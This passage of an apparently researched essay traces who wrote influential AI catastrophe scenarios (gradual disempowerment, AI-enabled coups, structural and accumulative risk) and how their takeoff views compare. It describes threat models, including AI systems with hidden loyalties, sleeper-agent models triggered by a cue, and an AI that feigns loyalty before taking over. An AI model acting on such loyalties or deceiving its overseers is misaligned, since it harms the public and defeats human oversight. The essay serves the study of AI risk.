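David Krueger was then at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. In November 2018 he and Jan Leike, with other researchers at DeepMind, had written a plan for aligning AI systems. That was more than five years before the paper, so he counts as a long-standing insider. He had also co-written ARCHES with Critch in 2020, but it left his view of takeoff unclear.

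Duvenaud, a professor at the University of Toronto, was known mainly for work on neural networks. He later led a team at Anthropic that tested AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and in October 2024 he co-wrote a paper on whether models could secretly sabotage their users. Judging by that record, he was new to the subject of gradual disempowerment. In a comment on LessWrong, he wrote that research on the older worry of a treacherous turn was still underfunded, and that gradual disempowerment was much less ready for researchers to work on.

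Nora Ammann worked at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and in Kulveit's group. She had helped start a programme that brought researchers from biology and the social sciences into AI safety, and in May 2024 she co-wrote a paper on building AI with mathematical guarantees of safety. She too looks like a newcomer, since both fall within the five years before "Gradual Disempowerment".

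Deger Turan was at the AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit, and Metaculus, a forecasting site. Douglas was at Telic Research when the paper came out and later described himself as a researcher in Kulveit's group. These jobs aren't enough to class either of them as an insider or a newcomer, because they don't show when either first worked on catastrophic risk.

In the paper, the six gave no sign that they had changed their minds about takeoff. They presented gradual progress as a possibility that others had neglected. Kulveit's disagreement with Christiano suggests that at least one of them had a motive other than a new forecast. Kulveit doubted that an AI could safely follow conflicting wishes, and he could have held that doubt whatever speed of takeoff he expected.

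## AI-enabled coups (2025)

In the gradual disempowerment account, people lose their influence without anyone setting out to take it. Tom Davidson, who criticised that account, was more worried that a few people would seize power on purpose. He, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the case in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Forethought published on 15 April 2025. In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group takes power using AI systems in place of human supporters. They argued that this could happen even in an established democracy, and that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies were the most likely to try it.

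### Why coups have needed helpers

Davidson told 80,000 Hours that plotters attempted about 400 coups in the second half of the twentieth century and that more than 200 succeeded, though rarely in mature democracies. In the August 2025 AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he explained how coups work using a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so each tries to end up on the winning side by guessing what the others will do. A minority can win if everyone believes it already has the army behind it. In a country like the United States, soldiers expect their colleagues to stay loyal to the constitution, which protects the government.

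Even after a successful coup, the new rulers need people to keep the country running. Davidson mentioned a coup in Ghana whose leaders became so unpopular that they handed power back to a more democratic government.

Elected leaders who remove the limits on their own power also need help. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for about 40 years before Hugo Chávez took office, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. Leaders who remove these limits must offer their supporters a cause to believe in, and officials may refuse the worst orders.

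AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and striking workers. Kulveit and colleagues also started from the fact that rulers need people, but in their account even the leaders may lose control, whereas in the coup account somebody ends up with nearly all of it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson for 80,000 Hours, remembered first reading the idea that rulers might stop needing people in a 2014 blog post by the economics writer Noah Smith.

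Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar considered AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, which was well beyond the systems of 2025. They estimated that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies, if each copy needed about as much computation as a human brain. If a company could run 100 million copies and its chief executive diverted 1% of them to a private project, those million copies would work as many hours as about 4.9 million people, because an AI system can work all 8,760 hours of the year and the average American works about 1,800.

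### Three risk factors

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worried that institutions would replace staff with AI systems loyal to whoever is in charge. In one of their examples, a country facing a dangerous rival hurries to buy robot soldiers. Engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles what they should do when the two conflict, so in some situations they will carry out illegal orders. People might accept this because armies already use equipment that can't refuse orders, such as tanks, and the law holds the operators responsible. That rule is reasonable as long as a tank needs a crew, because the crew can refuse an illegal order, but a tank that drives itself has no crew to refuse.

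An AI system might also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the public while secretly serving one person. Davidson found this more plausible than the older worry that an AI might come to deceive its makers by accident, because somebody would be working hard to produce the deception. Researchers at Anthropic had already built "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until they meet a particular cue. Davidson thought the systems of early 2025 were too crude to keep a loyalty hidden under thorough testing, but he worried about later ones, particularly once AI does the research that produces its successors. A loyalty that one person introduced at that stage could pass from each generation to the next and reach an army years later.

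The third risk factor is exclusive access to the most capable systems, which could arise even if governments and armies didn't use AI. If many groups had equally good AI, they could keep one another in check. But the cost of developing a leading system was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, a project costing $100 million would cost about $1.6 billion three years later. Fewer organisations would be able to pay, and a government might merge those that remained. Access could narrow inside a company too. Hundreds of people help to build a leading model, and any of them might notice something wrong and report it. If AI replaces them, a few executives could be the only people who know what the newest system can do.

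These conditions make one another worse. A chief executive whose AI researchers obey every instruction could have them build hidden loyalties into later systems, and someone with exclusive access to the best AI could hide those loyalties from everyone else's tests.

None of this requires AI developers to fail at alignment, since a plotter needs an AI that reliably does what its operator wants. An unnoticed alignment failure could also lead to a coup, if an AI with its own goals pretends to be loyal, helps its patron into office and then takes over. Davidson compared this to the conquistadors, who helped local groups against one another before taking power.

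The danger could also spread beyond one country. Davidson cited Carl Shulman's estimate that Britain's share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. The United States already produces about 25%. If AI let it outgrow the rest of the world by the same factor as Britain did, its share would rise to about 74%, and whoever controlled the country would control most of the world's economy.

### Objections

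Wiblin asked whether business leaders and ordinary politicians in countries like the United States would want to stage a coup. Davidson replied that people seldom think seriously about crimes that have no chance of succeeding, and that AI might give a coup a chance. He expected a powerful person to keep seeking a little more influence, always with a good reason and without planning a coup from the start, until an AI adviser pointed out that the last step was possible. Companies have drifted into serious crimes before. Volkswagen's engineers designed software that made the company's cars run cleanly only during emissions tests, and many people must have gone along with it.

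A better reason for optimism is that people can see the danger coming. Davidson agreed with this one. Power is widely spread today, almost everyone would lose from a coup, and he thought people would more likely than not prevent one. But the evidence may be ambiguous. If somebody suspects but can't prove that an army's AI has a hidden loyalty, officials worried about a foreign rival may buy the system anyway. Davidson declined to give a probability, but said he couldn't be confident that the chance of a tiny group seizing the United States was below 1%. Wiblin put the chance a fair bit higher.

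Davidson argued that having AI to advise and defend them might not protect other people from a coup, because they might get it six or twelve months late or ignore its warnings. This argument depends on one project pulling well ahead. He also said that two or three comparable projects might be enough to stop a coup, because each could inspect the others' systems. Forethought acknowledged that four groups had trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020 and more than twenty had done so since, which points away from concentration. Davidson and his co-authors still expected the number to shrink, because costs were rising and AI might speed up the leader's research. Rising costs hadn't reduced the number by 2025, so their case rests heavily on the possibility that AI would speed up the leader's research.

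People also disagree about how much AI could help a politician. Davidson doubted that it could persuade people of absolutely anything, since they mostly trust those they have known for years. An American president seeking absolute power legally would also need large majorities in Congress and among the states to change the constitution, and senators serve six-year terms. He therefore thought this route would be slow unless a president first gained control of an automated army.

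The people best placed to stage a coup may also control the safeguards against one. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wanted AI companies to log and review how their staff use powerful models, let outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties, and give several independent groups access to the best systems. A chief executive could weaken these rules, but somebody would probably notice if the rules were already routine while the company still employed thousands of people. A company also can't cancel government oversight on its own. Davidson thought executives might accept strict rules before any of them had a real opportunity to seize power.

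Ordering military AI to obey the law can still go wrong, because someone has to decide what an unclear law means. If the AI follows whatever the people who wrote it privately intended, they gain enormous power. If it always defers to a court, the judges could stage a coup. Human soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that suddenly claimed the powers of the president and the legislature, but a perfectly obedient AI would not. If the AI interprets the law itself, someone may find an unexpected loophole. Forethought offered no complete solution and recommended testing systems on a very large number of strange cases.

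Some protections against a coup increase other risks. Sharing powerful AI widely could put it in the hands of terrorists, so Davidson and his co-authors recommended that several government bodies oversee military uses instead. A single national project could reduce racing and guard its systems against theft, but it would leave no one outside the project able to check them. If the army adopts AI slowly to avoid a coup, a private company with advanced robots might become stronger than the army.

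Wiblin also asked whether rule by a small group would be so bad if the alternative was a muddled future. Davidson thought it would be, partly because people who seize power are unusually likely to be cruel or narcissistic. He added that people with different values can bargain when power is spread out. Someone who cares about nature and someone who cares about distant galaxies could both get nearly everything they want, but if one ruled alone, the other might get nothing.

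### How fast AI has to improve

An army has to buy autonomous weapons before anyone can turn them against the government, and Davidson expected that to take years. He thought an elected leader might need ten years to gain absolute power, though opponents might lose any realistic chance of stopping the leader after four. The quickest route he could imagine was for a company to build its own military force, which might conceivably happen within a few years if AI progress became explosive.

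But Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the pace of improvement was "a big risk factor", because a very fast takeoff would widen the gap between the leading project and everyone else. In work that Forethought cited before its publication, he gave a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully automated AI research, which is nine times the recent rate.

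If one company automates its research four months before its closest competitor, its lead becomes equal to three years of progress at the pre-automation rate. That is about the time between the release of GPT-2, which wrote fairly coherent paragraphs, and the release of ChatGPT. The competitor may eventually catch up, but for a while the leader has much more capable AI.

Davidson's account of AI-enabled coups is much closer to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* than to Christiano's 2019 story. As in Bostrom's book, rapid growth turns a modest lead into a decisive strategic advantage, but a person rather than the AI uses that advantage. Davidson's account also doesn't need a discontinuity.

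An AI-enabled coup doesn't strictly need a fast takeoff either. A government that merged all its country's AI companies might give the combined project a lead of many years, and institutions might choose obedient AI whatever the rate of progress. But most routes to a coup become more dangerous as progress speeds up.

### Davidson's 2023 forecast

Davidson had already spent years on this question. In 2023, while working for the funder Open Philanthropy, he published a model of takeoff based on how much computation developers need to train an AI system. He measured takeoff from when AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their value, to when it could do all of them. His best guess was that training an AI that could do all the tasks would take 10,000 times as much "effective compute" as training one that could do 20%. Effective compute counts better algorithms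 as well as more computation.

Davidson thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold each year during takeoff, and might grow a hundredfold. A 10,000-fold increase would take about 5.7 years at fivefold annual growth and two years at hundredfold growth. A three-year takeoff would require about 22-fold growth each year.

AI progress in the model speeds up partly because AI helps to improve AI. Davidson's cautious guess was that AI able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks would also do 20% of those in AI research, making that research about 1.3 times as fast. His more aggressive guess was 40% of the research tasks, making it 1.8 times as fast. The effect grows as AI takes over more of the work, and in his simulations it shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

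His probabilities, all on the assumption that AI learns to do every cognitive task by 2100, depended on where he started counting and how hard such AI is to build:

| Takeoff takes less than | From 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks | From 20% of AI research tasks | From 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, if full automation needs 100,000 times less computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | – | – |
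| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

He warned that the numbers were still changing and not robust, especially the chance of a takeoff shorter than three months. The takeoffs in the second column are longer because they are measured from an earlier point, as he expected AI to automate its own research before the wider economy. He also thought AI would probably go from matching human professionals to far surpassing them in less than a year, unless people chose to slow down.

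These forecasts are hard to compare with Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which is about world output, because Davidson was forecasting what AI *could* do. He guessed that, if AI was aligned, businesses would take about ten years to go from using it for 20% of economic tasks to using it for more than 95%. He also thought that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, roughly a tenth of the total. World output might still double over four years before it doubled in one, but the table doesn't show whether it would.

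Davidson thought takeoff might last less than a year even without a sudden jump, and in April 2023 he published an essay called *Continuous doesn't mean slow*. He continued this work in two 2025 papers, one with Daniel Eth on whether automated AI research would set off an intelligence explosion through better software alone, and one with Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill on three types of intelligence explosion. None of this work suggests that he turned to coups because he had stopped expecting a fast takeoff.

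### When the three began this work

Davidson has also worked at Britain's AI Security Institute and is on the board of Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI. He and Finnveden did most of the research for the coup report while they were at Open Philanthropy. In the 80,000 Hours interview, published in April 2025 but recorded before the report came out, Davidson said Finnveden had worked on the subject the longest, but full-time for less than a year. Finnveden probably started full-time in 2024.

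Finnveden had earlier written *AGI and Lock-in* with Jess Riedel and Shulman, about whether advanced AI could let people fix particular values or institutions in place for a very long time. It first came out in 2022, although Forethought dates it to 2023. The coup report also covers this possibility, warning that AI could let a coup's leaders stay in power indefinitely. But people could lock in their values after a fast takeoff or a slow one, so the earlier paper's subject doesn't show which Finnveden expected.

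Hadshar had worked with Davidson on two papers, one on the types of intelligence explosion and one on whether Western countries should have a single project to build human-level AI. Forethought dates both to 2025, which is too close to the coup report to show when she started working on catastrophic AI risk, or what she expected about takeoff before then.

If Davidson's 2023 work and Finnveden's 2022 paper were their first on catastrophic AI risk, both men were newcomers by the five-year rule. Neither had come from the study of coups. Davidson was a specialist in takeoff, and both had worked for a funder with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Shulman, a long-standing insider who had written about AI races in 2016, commented on the report. According to Davidson, Shulman had already been talking about human power grabs for a few years, though the subject may have been new to most people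 in the field.

Davidson attributed the shift mainly to his views on alignment. He was more optimistic than many people in the field that developers would solve it, which made him relatively more interested in what people might do with AI that obeyed them. He thought earlier researchers had focused on AI takeover because they expected alignment to be very hard and thought a human ruler might still build a good future while an AI with alien values would not. They may also have worried that talking about power grabs would lead people to accuse particular politicians or executives.

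## Structural and accumulative risk: stories from governance researchers, philosophers and newcomers

Most of the stories so far came from people who already worked on AI risk, but outsiders may have contributed more to the change. Political scientists and historians study wars and other disasters that nobody intended, so we would expect them to look for similar dangers in AI whatever they thought about takeoff.

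The dates fit this explanation. *AI Governance*, a research agenda (Dafoe, August 2018), listed four ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and only one involved misaligned AI. The others were totalitarian rule that nobody can overthrow, war between great powers, and competition that makes everyone give up what they value. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 11 February 2019) described harm that AI could do even if it worked as designed and nobody misused it. Christiano published *What failure looks like* five weeks later.

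### How Dafoe came to the subject

Allan Dafoe is a political scientist who wrote his doctorate on war and peace between great powers. He told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, that he had wanted to study AI since he was an undergraduate but had put it off. He used to reassure friends that there was still time, because machines couldn't beat people at Go. After AlphaGo appeared in 2016, he got in touch with Bostrom, and they began to work together.

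That November Dafoe, then an assistant professor at Yale, and Russell defended Bostrom's book in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni had used a survey to argue that few experts saw superintelligence as a threat. Dafoe and Russell replied that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive. Bostrom's survey had asked about the consequences, and more than half of respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad for humanity.

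So Dafoe started out defending the older worry about misaligned AI, though he and Russell didn't discuss the speed of takeoff. Counting from their article, he had been writing about catastrophic AI risk for less than two years when his agenda came out, so he was a newcomer.

He thought AI could be dangerous before it reached superintelligence. He told Wiblin and Harris that the AI of 2017, given more data, sensors and computing power, could already cause mass unemployment, let a few companies dominate world markets and help governments watch everybody. He also worried that autonomous weapons would fire on citizens when soldiers might refuse, a concern that later became central to the account of AI-enabled coups.

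### Harm without misuse or accident

Remco Zwetsloot was a doctoral student in political science at Yale when he and Dafoe wrote their article. At the time, researchers usually sorted AI dangers into misuse, such as a terrorist's drone, and accidents, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this drew attention to the last person or machine in a long chain of causes. They added a third category, structural risk, which comes from how a technology changes the choices people face.

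Their historical example was the European railways before the First World War. The trains ran as intended, but the timetables interlocked, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this helped start and widen the war.

AI might affect nuclear deterrence in a similar way. Suppose two nuclear powers are in a crisis and neither wants a war. On an invented scale, a country loses 100 if it is hit first, and still loses 90 if it strikes first, because the other side's submarines survive and hit back. If a government thinks the chance of an enemy strike is p, it expects to lose 100p by waiting, so it should strike first only if p is above 90%.

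Now suppose both sides get faster missiles, and AI that finds submarines using data from undersea sensors. A first strike would then destroy most of the other side's weapons, so the attacker would lose only 30, and striking first would make sense once p is above 30%. A false alarm that persuades one government there is a 40% chance of attack could now start a war, whereas before it would have been frightening but harmless. Each government also knows that the other has become quicker to strike, which raises its own estimate of p.

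A more patient leader in one country helps only partly, because the other country will still strike at 30%. But if both countries agree to leave each other's submarines alone, the threshold goes back up to 90% for both. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted more work on remedies like this, which change the situation for everyone at once, and mentioned the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a precedent. They thought it was not yet clear how plausible the nuclear scenario was.

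The situation people are in can also make AI itself more dangerous. An Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018 had detected the victim early enough to stop, though commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

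Most people would still call the crash an accident, which shows how hard the categories are to separate. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone warned that structural risk will have vague boundaries if it means any risk in which structural causes are especially important. They also thought one version of the idea was essentially the same as Critch's robust agent-agnostic process.

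Dafoe broadened the argument in a 2020 essay on AI governance. He compared AI to the combustion engine, which brought urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change, for which no one person was to blame. He also described three ways to imagine advanced AI: as a single superintelligence, as a crowded ecology of many systems, and as a general-purpose technology like electricity. He thought the first was most useful if takeoff was fast, and that people worried about human extinction neglected the other two.

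One reader objected that competition doesn't always make products less safe. Customers often pay more for safe cars, and when Ford offered seat belts as a $27 option, only 2% of buyers took them, so the customers were the ones who didn't want the safety. The reader thought competition was a problem for AI because an unsafe system can hurt people who never bought it. Dafoe agreed that this makes a race much worse, but argued that competitors may take too many risks even if they endanger only themselves. Anything one side does to improve its chance of winning reduces the other's, so both put more into winning than is good for them jointly.

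### Bostrom's colleagues

By 2018 Dafoe was directing the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford. GovAI (2018) called Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute its institutional home in its annual report. Zwetsloot was an affiliate of the centre, and he and Dafoe thanked the institute for its support in their article on structural risk. In the agenda, Dafoe thanked Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Grace, Shulman and Rose Hadshar. Hadshar later co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, so she was in touch with these researchers by 2018 even if she had published nothing on the subject.

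Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, also worked with the governance researchers Dafoe and Flynn. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), first drafted in 2016, they asked what governments should do if superintelligence were coming this century. They assumed, without arguing for it, that an intelligence explosion was plausible. They also suggested that it might be worth preferring a path that gives one actor a decisive strategic advantage, which that actor could use to stabilise the world if countries failed to cooperate. Bostrom had proposed much the same remedy in 2004.

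Dafoe was new to the field, but his fourth catastrophe, in which competition erodes what people value, also has an older source. In the 2020 essay he traced it to Bostrom's 2004 paper and noted similar ideas in the work of Christiano and Hanson.

Dafoe left open whether takeoff would be sudden or gradual. In the agenda, he set out several ways progress could be sudden and broad. For example, many abilities might depend on one missing piece, or the world might already have far more computing power than a new algorithm needs. He also told Wiblin and Harris that training a system took between one million and 100 million times as much computing power as running it. A lab that had just trained its first human-level AI could therefore use the same machines to run perhaps ten million copies. Against sudden, broad progress, he cited Hanson, Christiano and Grace, and noted that AI had so far advanced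 gradually and unevenly.

He said that if AI gained most of its important abilities at the same explosive moment, much of his proposed research on which abilities would arrive first would be unproductive. Part of his programme therefore assumed gradual progress, although he never committed himself to that view. The idea of structural risk doesn't depend on that assumption, because a race to build the first superintelligence also pushes people to take risks they would rather avoid.

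Zwetsloot's early view of takeoff is unknown. His staff profile at CSET, the Georgetown research centre he joined in 2019, lists training in political science and international relations and an earlier job at OpenAI. He came to AI from the study of international politics, and structural risk applies that field's ideas about war directly to AI.

### Garfinkel's doubts about the classic arguments

Ben Garfinkel studied physics, mathematics and philosophy before turning to international relations, and worked with Dafoe at Oxford. By 2018 they had written a paper on how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more. In a July 2020 interview on the Future of Humanity Institute's website, he explained why he found Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments less convincing than many of his colleagues did.

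One of his doubts was about the "brain in a box" scenario, as he called it, in which a single system goes from unimpressive to superhuman while the rest of the world stays much the same. If abilities arrive more smoothly, people will encounter milder versions of the problem first and will have other AI systems to help them.

Garfinkel also doubted the step from "most possible goals are dangerous" to "the AI we build will probably be dangerous", because engineers don't pick designs at random. A car's four doors can be open or shut in sixteen combinations, and only one has all four shut, but nearly every car on the road has all its doors shut.

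His other objection was that developers improve a system's capabilities and its goals through the same training, rather than building a very capable mind first and then adding a goal. A cleaning robot that pours bleach on the carpet is a bad cleaner, not a good one with the wrong values, because knowing what to leave alone is part of cleaning well. Its makers would keep working on it before they sold it.

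This is a good reason to expect developers to notice crude mistakes. It is less reassuring about Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which the system knows what people want but doesn't share their goals.

By early 2020, Garfinkel had judged a sudden jump less likely, which makes him one of the clearest cases of a governance researcher with a public view of takeoff. He was still a newcomer by the five-year rule and worked in Bostrom's institute. He offered no detailed catastrophe scenario of his own. Hear This Idea (2023), a podcast that interviewed him again, introduced him as someone who takes existential risk from AI seriously but wants more rigorous arguments for it.

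### Sorting the takeover stories

In September 2021 Clarke and Samuel Martin sorted the stories in which AI systems with undesirable goals end up making the most important decisions about the future. They asked whether AI abilities jump far above the earlier trend, whether one system takes over or many do, and how the goals go wrong. Christiano's Part I is an example of outer misalignment, and the influence-seekers in his Part II are an example of inner misalignment. Their sorting of the stories described in earlier sections looks like this:

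| Story | Sudden jump? | Who takes over | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's kind of takeover | Yes | One system | Outer or inner |
| Critch's story about DAOs | Yes | Many systems | Outer |
| Christiano's Part I | No | Many systems | Outer |
| Critch's slower production webs | No | Many systems | Outer |
| Christiano's Part II | No | Many systems | Inner |
| Kokotajlo's soft takeoff | No | One system | Either |

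Every combination of speed and number has at least one story. This weakens the idea that multipolar stories follow from a belief in slow takeoff, although most of the multipolar stories in the table involve gradual progress.

The classification covers only takeovers by AI, so it leaves out a nuclear war that AI makes more likely and a dictator with obedient robots. Clarke and Martin were not proposing a new catastrophe. Martin had written about takeoff the year before, in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*

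### Many small blows

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, came to the subject from AI ethics, where researchers worry about harms such as discrimination, surveillance and misinformation. In 2023 she and a colleague wrote about AI systems that manipulate people. Debate about AI was split at the time. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak about existential risk, said on CNN that the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru had different concerns from his, and that he did not think hers were "existentially serious".

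Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argued that the two kinds of concern might be about the same catastrophe. Under what she called the decisive hypothesis, an existential catastrophe is one abrupt event, usually caused by a superintelligence. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms weaken institutions, markets and trust until a further shock causes a collapse that people can't recover from.

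To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a society can absorb a shock of up to 100. Every year AI does 12 points of damage through fraud, hacking, lost jobs and false news, and repairs restore 5, so the society loses 7 points a year. After eight years it can absorb a shock of 44, so it would survive a financial crisis of size 40. After nine years it can absorb only 37, and the same crisis would be fatal. Historians might blame the crisis, although it would have done little lasting harm a decade earlier.

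The story depends on damage outpacing repair. If people restored 12 points a year, nothing would accumulate. Societies do learn to deal with fraud and false news, so a critic could accept that all these harms are real and still doubt that they add up to a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh discussed what kinds of evidence could show where the critical threshold lies but left finding it to other work, so the hypothesis is hard to test for now.

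Accumulative risk also differs from gradual disempowerment, in which people can lose control permanently while everything seems to run well. Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario ends in a breakdown that everybody would notice.

Kasirzadeh was a newcomer if the 2024 paper was her first on existential risk. Her early view of takeoff is unknown. Her hypothesis needs enough time for harms to build up before a superintelligence determines the outcome, but she presented it as a second route to catastrophe, so someone who expected a fast takeoff could accept that both routes are possible.

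### When states stop needing their citizens

In April 2025, Drago and Laine published *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series that starts with AI replacing workers. They imagined a chief executive in 2030 who can pay $10,000 a year for an AI system that does a junior employee's work faster and better. The company stops hiring graduates, then uses a recession as an excuse to lay off its junior staff. As the systems improve, they replace managers, and in a few companies the board eventually replaces the chief executive too. Drago and Laine called this pyramid replacement.

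Drago and Laine also thought that money would matter more after AI replaced workers. Today, rich investors have to find talented people and persuade them to help, so people without money have a way to rise. If anyone with enough computers could run copies of the best researcher in the world, investors would no longer need those people. Drago and Laine feared a society in which people owe their position to their parents' wealth or to a relative who once worked at OpenAI.

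The curse in the title is a version of the resource curse, the tendency of countries with a lot of oil or minerals to have poorer citizens than countries without them. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine compared AI revenue to oil revenue, but they expected companies as well as governments to lose their reasons to invest in people.

Oil states have turned out differently, however. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same autocrat in power since the 1970s, when both countries were very poor. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared the two countries, think rulers keep as much of the money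 as they can without endangering their own power.

If that is right, an autocrat spends on welfare mainly when citizens are a threat, and an automated army would make them less threatening. Drago and Laine had another reason to expect the new curse to be stronger than the old one. Oil runs out, so oil states have some reason to prepare for a future without it, whereas AI keeps improving.

They suggested watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, the Democratic Republic of the Congo about a third from mining, and Saudi Arabia 75% from oil. When other countries' figures start to look like those of these three, they wrote, the curse is taking hold. But the share of revenue can't be the whole explanation, because Norway and the Congo are very close on this measure,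 yet Norway has a national fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen and most people in the Congo live on less than $2.15 a day.

Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cited research showing that most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. This is encouraging for some of the countries most likely to profit from AI, but they were less hopeful because few states are as well run as Norway.

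They wanted AI that helps people do their jobs and that ordinary people control, as well as stronger democratic institutions. They also wanted better protection against AI disasters, partly because fear of disasters gives governments a reason to centralise power. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn had been willing to consider a single dominant actor for that reason.

Drago later co-founded a start-up called Workshop Labs, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025). Rudolf Laine wrote a blog essay in 2023 about an economy with no people left in it, and in 2024 he led a study of how much language models know about themselves. Both look like newcomers, though they knew the older literature. They thanked Duvenaud and Ngo, and linked to Critch's account of industrial dehumanization.

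Their argument doesn't depend much on the speed of takeoff, and they wrote that most people might lose their power gradually or suddenly. In an earlier version, Drago put the chance of AI outperforming people at most economically valuable work within twenty years at more than 90%. He expected the outcome to be fixed one to five years after such systems became widely available.

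## Counting the authors: steady views, changed minds and newcomers

Eleven people wrote the four central texts: Christiano's *What failure looks like*, Critch's production web, *Gradual Disempowerment* and *AI-Enabled Coups*. In the table, an author's year of entry is the year of their first known public work on catastrophic AI risk. The takeoff record covers only what each author had said before their text came out.

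| Author | Entry | Discipline | Takeoff record | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | 2013 | Computer science | 2014: fast change without discrete jumps; 2018: slow takeoff likelier than fast | Steady gradualist |
| Andrew Critch | 2012, by his own account | Mathematics | No record found | Insider, view unknown |
| Jan Kulveit | 2018 | Physics | 2022: continuous progress | Steady gradualist |
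| Raymond Douglas | No record found | No record found | No record found | Unclassified |
| Nora Ammann | Between 2020 and 2024 | No record found | No record found | Newcomer |
| Deger Turan | No record found | No record found | No record found | Unclassified |
| David Krueger | 2018 | Machine learning | No record found | Insider, view unknown |
| David Duvenaud | 2023 | Machine learning | No record found | Newcomer |
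| Tom Davidson | 2023 | AI forecasting | 2023: continuous, probably about three years | Newcomer |
| Lukas Finnveden | 2022 | No record found | No record found | Newcomer |
| Rose Hadshar | No record found | No record found | No record found | Unclassified |

Kulveit's place among the steady gradualists depends on one post, his *Continuity Assumptions* (2022). He argued that if progress is continuous, some AI systems will fall between weak and dangerous. Developers could then test a model for deception throughout its training, and they would see it deceive badly before it could deceive well. He thought this would help but would not be enough. Even if people aligned each system almost perfectly, he wrote, they might end up "completely powerless and also clueless about what's actually happening". This is the central idea of *Gradual Disempowerment*, which appeared two and a half years later,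 and he wrote that continuity might make the problem harder.

But continuous progress can be very quick. A commenter asked whether smoothness would make any practical difference if an AI went from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours. Kulveit said it would, because developers who were watching could still stop partway. His post therefore shows that he didn't expect a jump, but not that he expected takeoff to last for years. Christiano's record is better evidence, since he wrote about both continuity and speed.

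Publication dates can make people look newer to AI risk than they are, and Krueger is an example. He told Canadian members of parliament that he was already worried about human extinction in 2012, when he went to Montreal to study machine learning. He also said that for most of his career the subject was taboo and researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it. In *Diary of a Doomer*, he recalled that as a student he had thought real AI probably wouldn't arrive in his lifetime, and had worried instead that technologies such as surveillance and psychological manipulation would make society worse. That worry is closer to gradual disempowerment than to *Superintelligence*, though it implies no view about takeoff.

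Duvenaud took a different route. When Gates (2022), in *Interview with David Duvenaud*, asked how he had come to his work, he began with the website of the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. *David Duvenaud*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, dates his sabbatical at Anthropic to 2023–24. After the paper came out, he told 80,000 Hours that people would most likely lose influence gradually until much of the army was automated, and then probably lose the rest quickly, perhaps in a coup. This came too late to count as a takeoff record, but it shows that he didn't see gradual disempowerment as a replacement for faster disasters.

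Davidson's record is hard to label. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compared Davidson's forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Alexander had been calling this kind of takeoff "slow", and Davidson thought the name was wrong.

### Three ways to count

Counting by author gives one of six co-authors the same weight as a sole author. Giving each text one vote, split equally among its authors, corrects for this. Christiano then gets a whole vote, Davidson a third and Kulveit a sixth. Counting only lead authors assumes that they supplied most of the ideas. A little evidence supports this for *Gradual Disempowerment*, because Duvenaud credited Kulveit with developing the paper's argument about culture.

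| Way of counting | Steady gradualists | Changed minds | Insiders, view unknown | Newcomers | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven authors | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Four texts, one vote each | 1⅙ | 0 | 1⅙ | 1 | ⅔ |
| Four lead authors | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Eleven authors, insiders after three years | 2 | 0 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 3 |
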